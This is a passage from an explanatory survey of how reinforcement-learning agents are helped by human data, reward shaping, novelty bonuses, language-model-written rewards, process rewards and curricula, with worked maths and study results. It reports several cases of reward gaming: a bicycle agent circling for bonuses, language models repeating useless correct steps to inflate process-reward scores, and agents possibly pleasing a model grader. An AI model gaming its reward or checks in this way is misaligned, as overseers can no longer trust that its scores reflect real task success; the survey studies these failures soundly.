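Berner and colleagues also trained a smaller agent whose reward depended only on whether it won or lost. They rated agents on a scale where random play scores 0 and an agent 8.3 points ahead of its opponent wins about 80% of the time. The win-only agent reached 155, compared with about 100 for a scripted program that could beat beginners and 254 for the agent that beat the champions. It learned much more slowly than an agent with the full reward and played the early part of the game less well.

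This suggests that the extra rewards sped up learning but that an agent could learn a good deal without them. It doesn't show that rewarding only wins would have been enough to reach a professional level. The win-only agent still had the scripts, the prepared data and the self-play, which produces a winner in every game, as it did for AlphaZero. The designers also lengthened the agent's planning horizon from three minutes to an hour to suit the later reward, so the test changed more than the reward.

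The extra rewards didn't match winning perfectly. While fixing a bug, a team member found that setting 128 of the network's learned parameters to zero made the agent win about 55% of games against the unaltered version. The total reward stayed about the same, which may be why training had never produced this improvement.

### AlphaStar

StarCraft II is a strategy game in which two players gather resources, build bases and command armies on a map they can only partly see. DeepMind's AlphaStar relied much more on human play than OpenAI Five did. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues explain why in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*. An agent that has learned to fight well with ground units will use aircraft badly at first and lose more often, so training discourages it from building them. The agent is very unlikely to find by chance the thousands of actions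 needed to build aircraft and use them well.

AlphaStar first learned to imitate people from 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22%. It then trained on 16,000 wins by stronger players. Imitation alone put it above 84% of ranked human players.

AlphaStar was then trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. This stage still used human data in two ways. AlphaStar was penalized when its action probabilities moved away from those it had learned by imitation, and InstructGPT later used a similar penalty. In some games, AlphaStar was also rewarded for following a human player's strategy from a recorded game. One reward compared the first 20 things each had built, and was higher when fewer changes were needed to turn one list into the other. Another compared everything each had built or researched during the game. In its matches against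 people, AlphaStar was not given a human strategy to follow.

Vinyals and colleagues tested these uses of human data in a smaller experiment, with one map and one of the game's three playable races. They compared agents by Elo rating. A program that never acts scored 0, the game's easiest built-in opponent scored 418 and its "Elite" opponent 603. An agent trained without human data reached only 149. Imitation alone reached 936, and reinforcement learning from that starting point raised this only to 1,020. Adding the penalty for moving away from human play raised it to 1,400, and adding the rewards for following human strategies raised it further to 1,540.

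AlphaStar benefited most from human data when it used the data throughout training. Reinforcement learning that started from an imitating agent gained 84 Elo points, and a penalty for departing from that agent's behavior added another 380. The experiment stopped after $10^{10}$ steps, so it doesn't show that an agent without human data would never learn the game.

AlphaStar also needed suitable opponents. In StarCraft, strategy A can beat B and B can beat C while C beats A, so an agent that plays only its latest self may keep cycling through the same strategies. DeepMind therefore trained a league of 12 agents and regularly saved copies of them as extra opponents. It trained three main agents, one for each race, to beat all the others. These agents played more often against opponents they had trouble beating. An opponent they beat in a fraction $x$ of games got a weight of $(1-x)^p$. If $p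 = 2$, an opponent they beat half the time gets 25 times the weight of one they beat 90% of the time.

The other nine agents were "exploiters", which looked for weaknesses in the main agents or in the league as a whole. Their purpose was to force the main agents to fix their faults, so they didn't have to be good all-round players. In the smaller experiment, exploiters that targeted the main agents raised the main agents' rating from 1,540 to 1,693. Exploiters that targeted the whole league raised it to 1,824.

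AlphaStar received a list of units and their properties instead of images, but DeepMind limited its other advantages over people. It could take at most 22 different actions in any five seconds. It had to move a camera around the map, and it saw less detail about enemy units outside the camera's view. The camera made it play worse, and so did either tightening or loosening the limit on actions. Loosening the limit may have hurt because the agent then learned fast manoeuvres instead of more varied strategies.

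After 44 days of training, AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of active players on StarCraft II's official server. Google DeepMind (2019) says it played on the same maps and under the same conditions as human players, although it used only four of the seven maps then in play. It also played under anonymous accounts, so opponents couldn't study its games to prepare. The public games against OpenAI Five were a better test of whether people could find a weakness and exploit it repeatedly.

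### Diamonds in Minecraft

In Minecraft, players explore a randomly generated world made of blocks. To get a diamond, a player must cut down trees, make a wooden pickaxe, use it to collect stone for a better one, and then find and smelt iron for a third. Researchers have used this task for years to test how well agents carry out long sequences of actions, but they have changed the game in different ways.

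*Video PreTraining (VPT)* (Baker, Akkaya and colleagues, 2022) started with videos of people playing Minecraft. The web has plenty of these, but they don't record which keys the player pressed. OpenAI therefore paid contractors to play while software recorded their actions, and used 1,962 hours of these recordings to train a network that predicts the action at each moment of a video. The network uses later frames as well as earlier ones, which makes the task much easier. If a menu opens in the next frame, for example, the player must have just pressed the key for it. The network predicted 90.6% of key presses correctly.

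OpenAI used this network to label about 70,000 hours of web video, then trained a second network to imitate the labelled play. Training took nine days on 720 graphics processors. The imitating agent could chop trees and swim, but it made 0.19 crafting tables an hour, while the contractors made 5.44. Extra training on videos of the early game taught it to make stone tools. Reinforcement learning then taught it to make diamond tools, which takes skilled people more than 20 minutes and about 24,000 actions.

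The VPT agent played ordinary Minecraft with a mouse and keyboard at 20 actions a second, and had to drag items around the menus to craft anything. These controls make random exploration almost hopeless. Even an agent already facing a tree needs 60 attack actions in a row to collect one log. If it attacks at random half the time, the chance that 60 actions in a row are all attacks is $(1/2)^{60}$, or about one in $10^{18}$.

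**DreamerV3** learned from scratch to collect diamonds in Minecraft, without human data or a curriculum. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, describe it as the first algorithm to do so. It has three networks: a world model, an actor that chooses actions, and a critic that estimates future reward. The actor trains on 16-step sequences that the world model generates, and the critic estimates the reward beyond those steps. With the same settings for every task, DreamerV3 outperformed specialised algorithms across more than 150 tasks.

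In Minecraft, DreamerV3 still had help from rewards for milestones on the way to a diamond and from blocks that broke faster than usual. The faster blocks mattered a great deal because they removed the long run of identical actions that made it so hard for VPT to get its first log by chance. The milestone rewards mattered because the agent discounted future rewards by a factor of 0.997 per step. A reward 1,000 steps away counted for about 5% as much as an immediate one, so a diamond alone would have had almost no effect on the agent's first decisions.

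Hafner and colleagues report that DreamerV3 reliably finds diamonds in Minecraft, based on how many of the trained agents found at least one. An agent can meet that standard and still fail in most of its games. *TransDreamerV3* (2025) describes DreamerV3 as solving the diamond task only occasionally.

*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) introduced **Dreamer 4**, which returned to using human data. Its world model learned from recordings, at 20 frames a second, of contractors playing Minecraft. The agent learned to imitate the contractors' actions, then improved by reinforcement learning inside the world model, without practising in the real game. In tests, it received a series of prompts, each specifying the next intermediate task. It made a stone pickaxe in over 90% of games and an iron one in 29%, and found a diamond in 0.7%.

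Dreamer 4 had to learn everything from recordings, while DreamerV3 could try things in the real game, where blocks broke faster than normal. Dreamer 4's low success rate therefore doesn't show that it is a worse learner than DreamerV3. VPT's claim that reinforcement learning from scratch could not solve such tasks is compatible with DreamerV3's success, because VPT had to use the ordinary controls and break blocks at the normal speed.

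### Comparing the projects

| | OpenAI Five | AlphaStar | VPT | DreamerV3 | Dreamer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Reward** | Winning and 20 hand-weighted terms | Winning and following human strategies | Reinforcement learning after imitation | Milestones towards a diamond | Reinforcement learning inside a world model |
| **Environment changes** | 17 of 117 heroes, some items removed, varied starts | Four maps, league of opponents | Ordinary controls and block-breaking | Faster block-breaking | Learned simulation in place of the game during training |
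| **Built-in structure** | Game data instead of images, scripted purchases | Lists of units, limits on camera and actions | Separate network to label actions | World model, actor and critic | World model, prompts for each stage |
| **Human data** | No games to imitate | 971,000 recorded games | 1,962 labelled hours, about 70,000 hours of video | None | Contractors' recorded play |
| **Experience or compute** | About 770 petaflop/s-days for updates | 12 agents for 44 days, 32 specialised chips each | 9 days on 720 graphics processors for imitation | Own play in the game | No practice in the real game |
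| **Result** | Beat the world champions 2–0 | Above 99.8% of ranked players | Made diamond tools | Trained agents found diamonds | Diamonds in 0.7% of games |

Both competitive agents depended on human knowledge of the game, but they received it in different ways. OpenAI's designers wrote down which events were good and which items to buy, while DeepMind took similar information from recorded human games. Berner and colleagues point out that OpenAI Five's fixed shopping lists served much the same purpose as AlphaStar's human build orders. OpenAI Five is therefore good evidence that an agent can play at the highest level without imitating people, but weaker evidence that it can do so without human knowledge.

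The table can't show which combination is best. For example, the Dota agent rewarded only for winning beat a scripted program, while the StarCraft agent trained without human data scored below the easiest built-in opponent. StarCraft may be harder to learn without demonstrations, but other differences between the experiments could also explain the results. Scripts bought the Dota agent's items, while the StarCraft agent had to work out what to build, and the two experiments differed in length and almost everything else.

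The few controlled tests are more informative, and they didn't always support the designers' choices. OpenAI had penalised heroes for leaving their assigned part of the map, because the agents tended to crowd together. Removing the penalty in a later test made little difference. Most such tests covered only early or small-scale training. Berner and colleagues also say they made many design choices, including some large ones, for historical reasons or after only preliminary tests.

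Computing totals are hard to compare too, because they can leave out the work of finding a good design. After the champions' match, OpenAI trained a new agent from scratch with the final setup. Training took two months and about 150 petaflop/s-days, a fifth of the original amount, and the new agent beat the original in over 98% of games. OpenAI could do this only because ten months of earlier work had shown which setup to use.

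### Game agents built on pretrained models

Each agent in the table learned one game. DreamerV3's algorithm worked on many games but trained separately on each. Newer agents play many games with a single network. *SIMA 2* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes an agent built on Gemini Flash-Lite, a small version of Google's Gemini model. The agent takes the screen image as input and acts through a keyboard and mouse, with no access to the game's internal data.

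Most of SIMA 2's training data came from recordings of people playing games, paired with descriptions of what they were doing or instructions for it. A larger Gemini model added examples of reasoning and conversation to some of these recordings. The agent then trained by reinforcement learning on tasks that a program could check, some of which also gave shaped rewards. SIMA 2 received all four kinds of help, in addition to what Gemini had already learned.

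Pretraining gave SIMA 2 a broad understanding of language and images. It can follow instructions in French or Mandarin, although its gameplay data was in English. When a user told it to go to the house coloured like a ripe tomato, it inferred that it should look for a red house. But pretraining alone did not teach Gemini to play. Without gameplay training, Gemini Flash-Lite completed only 3.2% of the tasks in the training games, and the larger Gemini Pro completed 7.0%. With that training, SIMA 2 came close to the success rate of experienced human players on these tasks.

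The team also tested SIMA 2 on games it had not trained on. In Minecraft, it completed tasks in 26 of 50 categories, compared with two for its predecessor, SIMA 1. Gemini had probably learned a lot about Minecraft from the web, so some of this success may come from knowing the game's rules. ASKA, a Viking survival game released in 2024, is a better test of unfamiliar situations, and SIMA 2 beat its predecessor there too. People new to the games succeeded on about 19% of a sample of Minecraft tasks and 32% of a sample of ASKA tasks. The team warns against comparing these figures directly with the agent's, because people often failed by running out of time, while the agent more often failed by exploring badly.

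SIMA 2's full game training lowered its scores by about 15% on a mathematics test, 20% on a science test and 8% on a coding test, relative to the original model. The team calls these losses modest.

SIMA 2 can also practise without new human demonstrations. In ASKA, Gemini scored videos of the agent's attempts from 0 to 100, using a guide that the team had adjusted to match human preferences. After several rounds of training on these scores, the agent passed 50, the mark for success, across a fixed set of tasks. This is promising, but Gemini supplied both the training reward and the final score, so some of the gain could come from the agent learning to do things that Gemini scores highly, even if they don't help complete the task.

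*NitroGen* (2026) extends VPT's approach to more than 1,000 games. Its developers automatically extracted players' actions from 40,000 hours of public video and trained one model to imitate them. On games it had not seen, the pretrained model's success rate was up to 52% higher, in relative terms, than that of models trained from scratch. A rise from 20% to about 30% would be a gain of that size, and the agent would still fail most of its tasks.

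## Can a hand-designed reward speed up learning without changing the goal?

OpenAI Five and DreamerV3 learned from extra, hand-designed rewards for progress. An agent can sometimes collect such rewards without doing the task. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point, because part of each circle earned a reward and the rest carried no penalty.

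### A bonus that can't be farmed

Suppose a bicycle starts three steps from its goal. Reaching the goal pays 10 points and ends the attempt. The designer adds a bonus of 1 for each step nearer and 0 for each step away, and the discount factor is 0.99. Riding straight to the goal earns 2.97 in discounted bonuses plus 9.80 for arriving, or 12.77 in total. A bicycle that goes one step forward and one step back forever earns

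$$1 + 0.99^2 + 0.99^4 + \dots = \frac{1}{1 - 0.99^2} \approx 50.25$$

so the best policy is never to arrive. A goal reward of 50 would solve the problem here. Without discounting, no goal reward would be large enough, because the bonuses from going back and forth would grow without limit.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a kind of bonus that avoids this. The designer gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, which is a rough measure of how good the state is. When the agent moves from $s$ to $s'$, it receives an extra

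$$F(s,s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Ng and his co-authors proved that any policy that is best with this bonus is also best without it, and the other way round. To see why, add up the discounted bonuses along any path of $T$ steps:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

In this telescoping sum, every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. If the attempt ends, the designer sets the potential of the final state to zero, and the term $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ disappears. If the attempt never ends, discounting shrinks that term toward zero, as long as the potentials are bounded. Only $-\Phi(s_0)$ is left, which depends on where the agent started but not on what it did. The bonus therefore changes every policy's return by the same amount, so their ranking stays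 the same.

For the bicycle, let the potential be minus the distance to the goal.

| Behaviour | Total from a bonus of 1 per step nearer | Total from the potential-based bonus | Goal reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ride straight to the goal | 2.97 | 3.00 | 9.80 |
| Go back and forth forever | 50.25 | 3.00 | 0 |

With the potential-based bonus, going back and forth still earns about 0.06 for the first round trip. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) corrects the common claim that a loop earns no bonus. Looping gains nothing because the looping bicycle collects 3 points in tiny amounts, and the bicycle that rides straight collects the same total in three steps.

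Ng and colleagues also proved that any other change to the reward, apart from rescaling it, alters the best policy in some task, so the agent may learn a worse one. The change may still be harmless in the task at hand. A bonus that an agent can collect only once, such as one for picking up a key, can't cause endless loops. But *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) points out that even a one-time bonus can change which route the agent prefers, and an agent might go out of its way for a key it doesn't need.

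Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022) observe in *Unpacking Reward Shaping* that practitioners rarely use potential-based bonuses and usually rely on rewards that could bias the agent. They cite OpenAI Five as an example of a heavily hand-crafted reward.

### The same goal at a different speed

The theorem covers which policy is best, but not how long an agent takes to find it. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, showed what the bonus does during learning. Q-learning keeps a table of estimates $Q(s,a)$ of the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$. After each step, it makes a new estimate from the reward $r$ and the highest estimate for any action $b$ in the next state $s'$:

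$$r + \gamma\max_{b}Q(s',b)$$

The error is this new estimate minus the old one, and Q-learning corrects the old estimate by a fixed fraction of the error.

Suppose one learner starts with every estimate at zero and receives the potential-based bonus. Another receives no bonus but starts with every estimate in state $s$ equal to $\Phi(s)$. After the same first step, both calculate the error as $r + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$, so they make the same correction. Wiewiora proved that their corrections stay the same throughout training, so their estimates always differ by $\Phi(s)$. This difference is the same for every action in a state, so it doesn't affect which action looks best, and the two learners behave identically.

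A potential-based bonus is thus equivalent to an initial guess about how good each state is. The best policy doesn't change because experience eventually corrects the guess, but correcting a bad one can take a long time. Wiewiora warned that if the initial estimates are too low, an agent may need exponentially many steps to reach the goal for the first time. Estimates that are too high avoid this problem in an environment without randomness, because the agent keeps trying actions whose estimates it has not yet lowered.

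Even adding the same constant to every potential can affect learning speed, as Müller and Kudenko (2025) found in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*. Suppose a task gives a reward of −1 per step and all estimates start at zero. Shaping adds 0.3 for a good step and subtracts 0.3 for a bad one, so the totals are −0.7 and −1.3. Both are below zero, so the agent lowers its estimate for either action after trying it and next time prefers one it hasn't tried. With a discount factor of 0.99, subtracting 100 from the potential of every state except the final ones adds 1 to the total for every step that doesn't end the task. The totals become 0.3 and −0.3, and the agent repeats the good step as soon as it finds it.

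Müller and Kudenko tested this on Mountain Car, where an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill and loses 1 point per step. They used the car's speed as the potential. Only two of the constants they tried let the agent solve the task reliably, and the one that added 1 to the reward for each step gave the best policies. In Cart Pole, the agent earns 1 point for each step it keeps a pole upright. Constants that lowered this reward or left it unchanged helped the agent learn faster than it did without any bonus, but constants that raised it kept performance close to zero.

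The shift also rewards agents for ending an attempt, whether or not they reach the goal, because final states must keep a potential of zero. In the example with −100, any step that ends the attempt earns about 100 extra points. In a grid with a 1-point penalty per step, some of Müller and Kudenko's agents kept returning to a square where an earlier attempt had run out of time.

### When a hint saves experience

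Gupta and colleagues worked out when a designer's knowledge reduces the experience an agent needs. In their method, the designer supplies a rough guess $\tilde V(s)$ of the best return available from each state, and a factor $\beta$ such that the true value is never more than $\beta\tilde V(s)$. The algorithm uses the guess to cap its own estimates. It also uses the guess to scale the bonus for trying unfamiliar actions, so that it explores less in states that look unpromising.

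Suppose an agent is at a junction where turning right leads to a return of 0.9. The designer guesses that the left side is worth 0.3 and multiplies that by $\beta = 2$ to get an upper limit of 0.6. Once the agent has tried the left turn often enough to learn where it leads, it stops taking it and never has to explore the rooms beyond. If $\beta$ were 4, the limit would be 1.2, which is above 0.9, so the guess wouldn't rule anything out.

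The researchers measured learning by regret, which is the total return an agent loses by not following the best policy from the start. Over $T$ attempts of $H$ steps each, the main part of their bound on regret is, apart from slowly growing factors,

$$H\beta\tilde V^{\max}\sqrt{|S_{\text{remain}}|\,|A|\,T}$$

where $|A|$ is the number of actions, $\tilde V^{\max}$ is the highest guess, and $|S_{\text{remain}}|$ is the number of states that the guess can't rule out. Dividing by $T$ gives the average loss per attempt. To bring that average down to a given level, the number of attempts has to grow in proportion to the remaining states. A guess that rules out half the maze therefore saves about half the attempts.

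Their simulations support this. The guess helped a lot in a maze where the agent started in the middle of a long corridor with the goal at one end, because the agent could ignore the other half. It helped much less in a single corridor with the goal at the far end, where there was nothing to rule out. Guesses within a factor of 1.5 of the truth worked about as well as more accurate ones, while much less accurate guesses slowed learning, especially where only a few paths led to the goal. These results apply to a method that caps estimates, so they don't prove that a potential-based bonus would help as much.

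Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, tested potential-based bonuses on an agent that had to cross a 9-by-9 grid divided by a line of lava with a single gap. The agent could see only a 7-by-7 area, and stepping into lava ended the attempt with no reward. They compared a potential based on the straight-line distance to the goal with one based on the shortest safe path. They also tested a bonus for getting closer with no penalty for moving away, the same mistake as in the bicycle example. They ran each version ten times, for 3 million steps per run.

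| Reward during training | Success after training | Attempts ending in lava during the first 500,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Goal only | 76% | 22.5% |
| Goal and straight-line potential | 61% | 53.3% |
| Goal and shortest-path potential | 93% | 28.9% |
| Goal and bonus for getting closer, with no penalty | 0% | 7.7% |

The shortest-path potential helped because it led agents to the gap, which agents rewarded only for reaching the goal often failed to find. The straight-line potential can point directly into the lava. It seemed to do worse than no bonus, but the difference was small compared with the variation between runs. None of the 20 runs with the unpenalised bonus learned the task, including ten that had a wall instead of lava. With that bonus, going back and forth between two squares was worth about as much as reaching the goal.

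The deaths follow from the rule that final states have a potential of zero. All the other squares had negative potentials, so the agent earned a bonus for stepping into lava. With the straight-line potential, this bonus was about 0.5 for an agent halfway to the goal, compared with at most 0.12 for a safe step. Dying and reaching the goal earn the same total bonus over a whole attempt, so the agent can still learn that only the goal is worth reaching. But it dies more often while learning, which would be expensive with a real robot.

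A good potential didn't always help either. In the version with a wall, Khabibullaev and Dandekar reduced the agent's view to a 5-by-5 area. Three of ten runs with the shortest-path potential got stuck in loops and never learned, while all ten runs without it learned. Shifting the potential by a constant did not fix this, and the cause is still unknown. The experiments cover only two small tasks and one learning algorithm.

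How much an agent needs hand-designed rewards also varies widely between tasks. In *Position*, Park, Margolis and Agrawal (2024) replaced the shaped rewards for three simulated robots with sparse ones and changed nothing else. A robotic hand's score fell from 38,777 to 0 and a four-legged robot's fell from −45 to −2,789, while a walking humanoid's fell only from 7,554 to 5,237.

### Rewards for novelty

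To write a useful potential, a designer has to know roughly where the goal is. A designer who doesn't know can instead reward the agent for reaching unfamiliar situations. The simplest way is to give a bonus proportional to $1/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is how often the agent has tried an action in a state. After 100 tries, the bonus is a tenth of what it was after the first. The bonus fades as the agent learns, so the original reward gradually becomes the main influence on its behavior, even though the bonus isn't potential-based.

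Counting visits works in a small maze but not in a video game, where almost no screen appears twice. Researchers have instead used a statistical model to estimate how familiar a screen is and converted the estimate into a "pseudo-count". They can also train a network to predict what the agent will see next and use its error as the bonus. The error is large in unfamiliar places and shrinks as the network learns.

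Prediction error fails as a reward when something is permanently unpredictable. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) describes an experiment in which a simulated maze contained a television that showed a random picture whenever the agent pressed a button. The network could never predict the next picture, so the agent could earn more reward by watching television than by exploring. The television greatly slowed the agent's progress towards the goal.

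Burda, Edwards and colleagues addressed this with a different prediction task in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018). One network has fixed random weights and turns each screen into a list of numbers. A second network learns to produce the same numbers from the same screen, and its error is the bonus. The second network doesn't have to predict the next screen, so if the television shows 30 pictures in random order, it only has to learn 30 outputs, after which the pictures no longer produce a bonus. A television that kept producing completely new pictures could still distract the agent for much longer.

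Burda and colleagues tested the method on Montezuma's Revenge, where random play almost never earns a reward. Their agent averaged about 8,150 points, compared with about 4,750 for an average human player, and occasionally finished the first level. They believed it was the first to beat the human average without demonstrations or access to the game's internal state.

Better learning algorithms also contributed to such gains. *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019) compared several novelty bonuses using the same, stronger learning algorithm. Every method scored higher than originally reported, mostly because of the better algorithm. An older pseudo-count method matched the newer bonuses and reached 5,000 points within 200 million frames, or about 39 days of continuous play. The paper tested only the bonus from random network distillation, without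 the other techniques that had contributed to its original score.

Salimans and Chen's agent still scored far higher on this game, with 74,500 points, because a human demonstration showed it where the rewards were. Novelty bonuses don't give this information, so an agent may have to explore many places that don't matter. *HAC Explore* (2021) adds that random network distillation had not been shown to work over long distances in tasks with continuous actions, such as moving a robot's joints.

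### Rewards written by language models

Designers usually write a reward, train an agent, watch what goes wrong and revise the reward. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, gave this job to GPT-4. Their system works as follows:

1. GPT-4 receives the source code of a simulated environment and a description of the task in ordinary language. It writes 16 different reward functions as computer code.
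2. The system trains an agent with each reward function, and then measures how well each agent does the actual task.
3. GPT-4 receives the best reward function and a summary of how each of its parts changed during training. For example, the summary may show that one part stayed near zero, or that another grew so large that it drowned out the rest.
4. GPT-4 writes 16 revised versions, and the process repeats. A search has five rounds, or 80 training runs.

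Ma and colleagues tried Eureka on 29 tasks with 10 kinds of simulated robot. Its rewards beat those written by human experts on 83% of the tasks, with an average improvement of 52% on a normalised scale. On some tasks, the best reward function had little in common with the human one. They also combined Eureka with a curriculum to teach a simulated hand to spin a pen. The hand first learned to turn the pen to arbitrary positions and then to move it through a series of them quickly.

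Eureka's reward functions don't need to be potential-based, so Ng's guarantee doesn't cover them all. Eureka's safeguard is to score each reward function by how well the resulting agent does the real task. If a reward function made the bicycle ride in circles, the bicycle would not reach the goal, and Eureka would select another version. Park and colleagues describe human reward design in the same way, as an outer loop that tests agents on the original task. This safeguard requires a reliable measure of success and a simulator fast enough for dozens of training runs. It doesn't help if every agent in the first round scores zero, or catch faults that the measure of success misses.

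Recent work has been more cautious about such rewards. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* covers tasks with sparse rewards and a sequence of required stages. The rewards that language models designed for these tasks included penalties for standing still and other terms that aren't guaranteed to leave the goal unchanged. Small bonuses given at every step cause the most trouble, because an agent can collect more of them by delaying the end of the task.

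Other researchers have had models write the potential instead of the reward. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) describes a system that builds a potential with help from a model that can interpret images. The guarantee still holds when a potential changes over time, so the system can keep improving the potential during training, and the model's mistakes can't change which policy is best.

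*Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) acknowledges that a bad potential can still slow learning by any amount, even if the goal stays the same, for instance by steering the agent away from useful places. The paper's pilot experiment ran without the bonus to save computing time, so it doesn't show whether the language model's advice helps.

### Rewards for steps of reasoning

Language model developers face the same choice when they train a model to solve mathematics problems. They can use an outcome reward, which depends only on the final answer, or a process reward, which scores each step of the solution. A process reward can show where an attempt went wrong.

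*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared feedback on reasoning steps with feedback on final answers, using primary-school maths problems. Both led to similar numbers of wrong final answers, and outcome feedback needed less human labelling. But models can reach a right answer by faulty reasoning, and feedback on the steps was better at preventing this. With the paper's best methods, 3.4% of the solutions with correct answers contained a reasoning error, compared with 14.0% for the best earlier system. A reward model trained only on final answers partly learned to recognise good steps.

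*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) found a clearer advantage for process feedback on harder, competition-style problems. People labelled about 800,000 solution steps as correct, incorrect or neutral, and a reward model learned from the labels. A language model then wrote up to 1,860 solutions to each test problem, and the reward model picked the one it scored highest. That solution was correct for 78.2% of the problems, compared with 72.4% for a reward model trained on final answers and 69.6% for choosing the most common answer.

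Lightman and colleagues used the reward model to choose among finished solutions, not to train the language model that wrote them. Training with the scores is harder, because the language model can learn to exploit them. If every correct step earns 0.9 points, a five-step solution earns 4.5, and adding five true but useless steps doubles that to 9. *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024) describes models that learned to raise their scores by repeating correct steps that contributed nothing. One of its remedies rewards the difference between neighbouring scores, so that the total reward no longer grows with the number of steps.

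Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, also rewarded differences, scoring each step by how much it changed the chance that a separate model would go on to reach the right answer. If that chance goes from 20% to 50%, then to 40%, and finally to 100%, the steps earn 0.3, −0.1 and 0.6. These rewards add up to 0.8, the final result minus the starting chance, so extra steps can't raise the total. The intermediate values cancel as in Ng's proof, with the chance of success as the potential. Setlur and colleagues reported that training with these rewards needed a fifth to a sixth as many samples as training on outcomes alone, and gained more than 6% in accuracy.

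DeepSeek nevertheless set process rewards aside when it trained R1, a reasoning model it released in January 2025. Its report gives three reasons. Individual steps in general reasoning are hard to define. It is also hard to judge whether a step is correct, since automatic labels may be unreliable and human labels are too expensive at scale. Finally, a model trained on a reward model's scores will learn to exploit them, and retraining the reward model takes extra computation and complicates training. The DeepSeek team found process reward models useful for ranking finished answers, but thought they helped too little in training to justify the added computation and complexity. R1's success with simple checks of the final answer led many other developers to use outcome rewards.

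R1's results show that process rewards are unnecessary when a model already solves some of its practice problems and a program can check the answers. They are weaker evidence about very long tasks, where a correct final result may be too rare to learn from. Rewarding intermediate results helped Fu and colleagues' model on long problems, where worked solutions made its progress easier to judge.

Mathematical proofs are another exception, because there may be no final answer to check. With DeepSeekMath-V2, in November 2025, DeepSeek returned to judging the reasoning itself. It trained one model to grade whole proofs and point out their errors, and used the grades as a reward for a model that writes proofs. It kept improving the grader as the proofs got better, to make the grades harder to exploit. The system reached a gold-medal score on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad problems.

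## Does learning in a simplified or simulated world carry over?

Designers can also keep the reward the same and change the world an agent practises in. This can save a lot of training, but only if the agent can still do the task in the world where people need it done.

Some designers train agents on an easier version of the task, such as a maze with the exit close by. Others build a cheaper imitation of the world, such as a physics simulator for a robot or a program that behaves like an airline's booking system. Designers can also invent a world, such as a made-up country whose statistics an agent has to look up. An easier task may not require a skill that the real task does. An imitation may respond to the agent's actions differently from the real world, and an invented world may reward habits that are useless outside it.

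### Easier versions of the task

A curriculum orders training tasks from easier to harder. One way to build one is to start the agent near the goal and gradually move the start back, as Salimans and Chen did with Montezuma's Revenge. In *Ecological Reinforcement Learning*, Co-Reyes, Sanjeev and colleagues (2020) estimated how much such easier starts can reduce the search. Suppose a task has $k$ subtasks of $H$ steps each, and about one in $|A|$ possible actions moves the agent the right way. An agent that acts at random needs on the order of $|A|^{kH}$ tries to reach the reward. If training starts with only the last subtask and adds the earlier ones back one at a time, the agent needs about $k|A|^H$. With four actions and three subtasks of five steps, the number of tries falls from $4^{15}$, or about 1.07 billion, to $3 \times 4^5 = 3{,}072$.

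This saving depends on the first version being easy, each later version being close to the one before it, and the last version being the real task. If the last version isn't the real task, an agent can complete the whole curriculum and still be unable to do what people wanted.

Co-Reyes and colleagues also compared changing the world with changing the reward. Their agents mostly acted in small grid worlds that never reset, so an agent that wandered into an empty corner could stay there. In the hunting task, the agent had to pick up an axe and catch a deer that ran away. The helpful version of this world also contained easy deer, which walked towards the agent. Once the agent had eaten these, only deer that ran away remained, so the world returned to its original form by itself.

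Every agent earned 100 points for completing the task. Some agents also received hand-designed rewards, such as a small penalty that grew with the distance to the next object, or 1 point for picking an object up and −100 for dropping it. The researchers then tested all the agents in the original, unhelpful world. Agents that had trained in the helpful worlds did better on all five tasks. One agent with the distance penalty walked to the axe and then to the deer without touching either. Another agent, rewarded for picking objects up, took the axe and stood still.

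These results favour changing the environment over the kinds of reward shaping that designers often use. They don't show that changing the environment beats potential-based rewards, because neither of the added rewards had that form. The tasks were also tiny by modern standards, and most used an 8-by-8 grid.

More surprisingly, the agents also learned better when objects moved around at random. In one comparison, agents trained in an unchanging world without resets solved none of the test tasks, while agents trained in a randomly changing one solved 70%. Adding resets raised this to 95%. The random movement exposed the agents to situations they would not have reached by themselves, and the benefit lasted when the researchers tested them in the unchanging world. Too much movement made learning harder. A training world that differs from the real one can therefore prepare an agent better than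 an exact copy would.

### Letting software choose the levels

A hand-made curriculum requires someone to judge what the agent is ready for. In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) gave this job to a network. Their method, PAIRED, has one network that designs mazes and two that try to solve them, a learner and a rival. The designer's reward is an estimate of the learner's regret:

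$$\text{regret} \approx R_{\text{rival}} - R_{\text{learner}}$$

The designer's reward is the rival's score minus the learner's, so if the rival scores 0.9 in a maze and the learner 0.2, the designer earns 0.7. The reward is zero if the maze is impossible and both fail, or if it is trivial and both succeed. The designer therefore does best with mazes that are solvable but beyond the learner. Learners trained this way solved unfamiliar mazes more often than learners trained on random mazes or on mazes designed only to make them fail.

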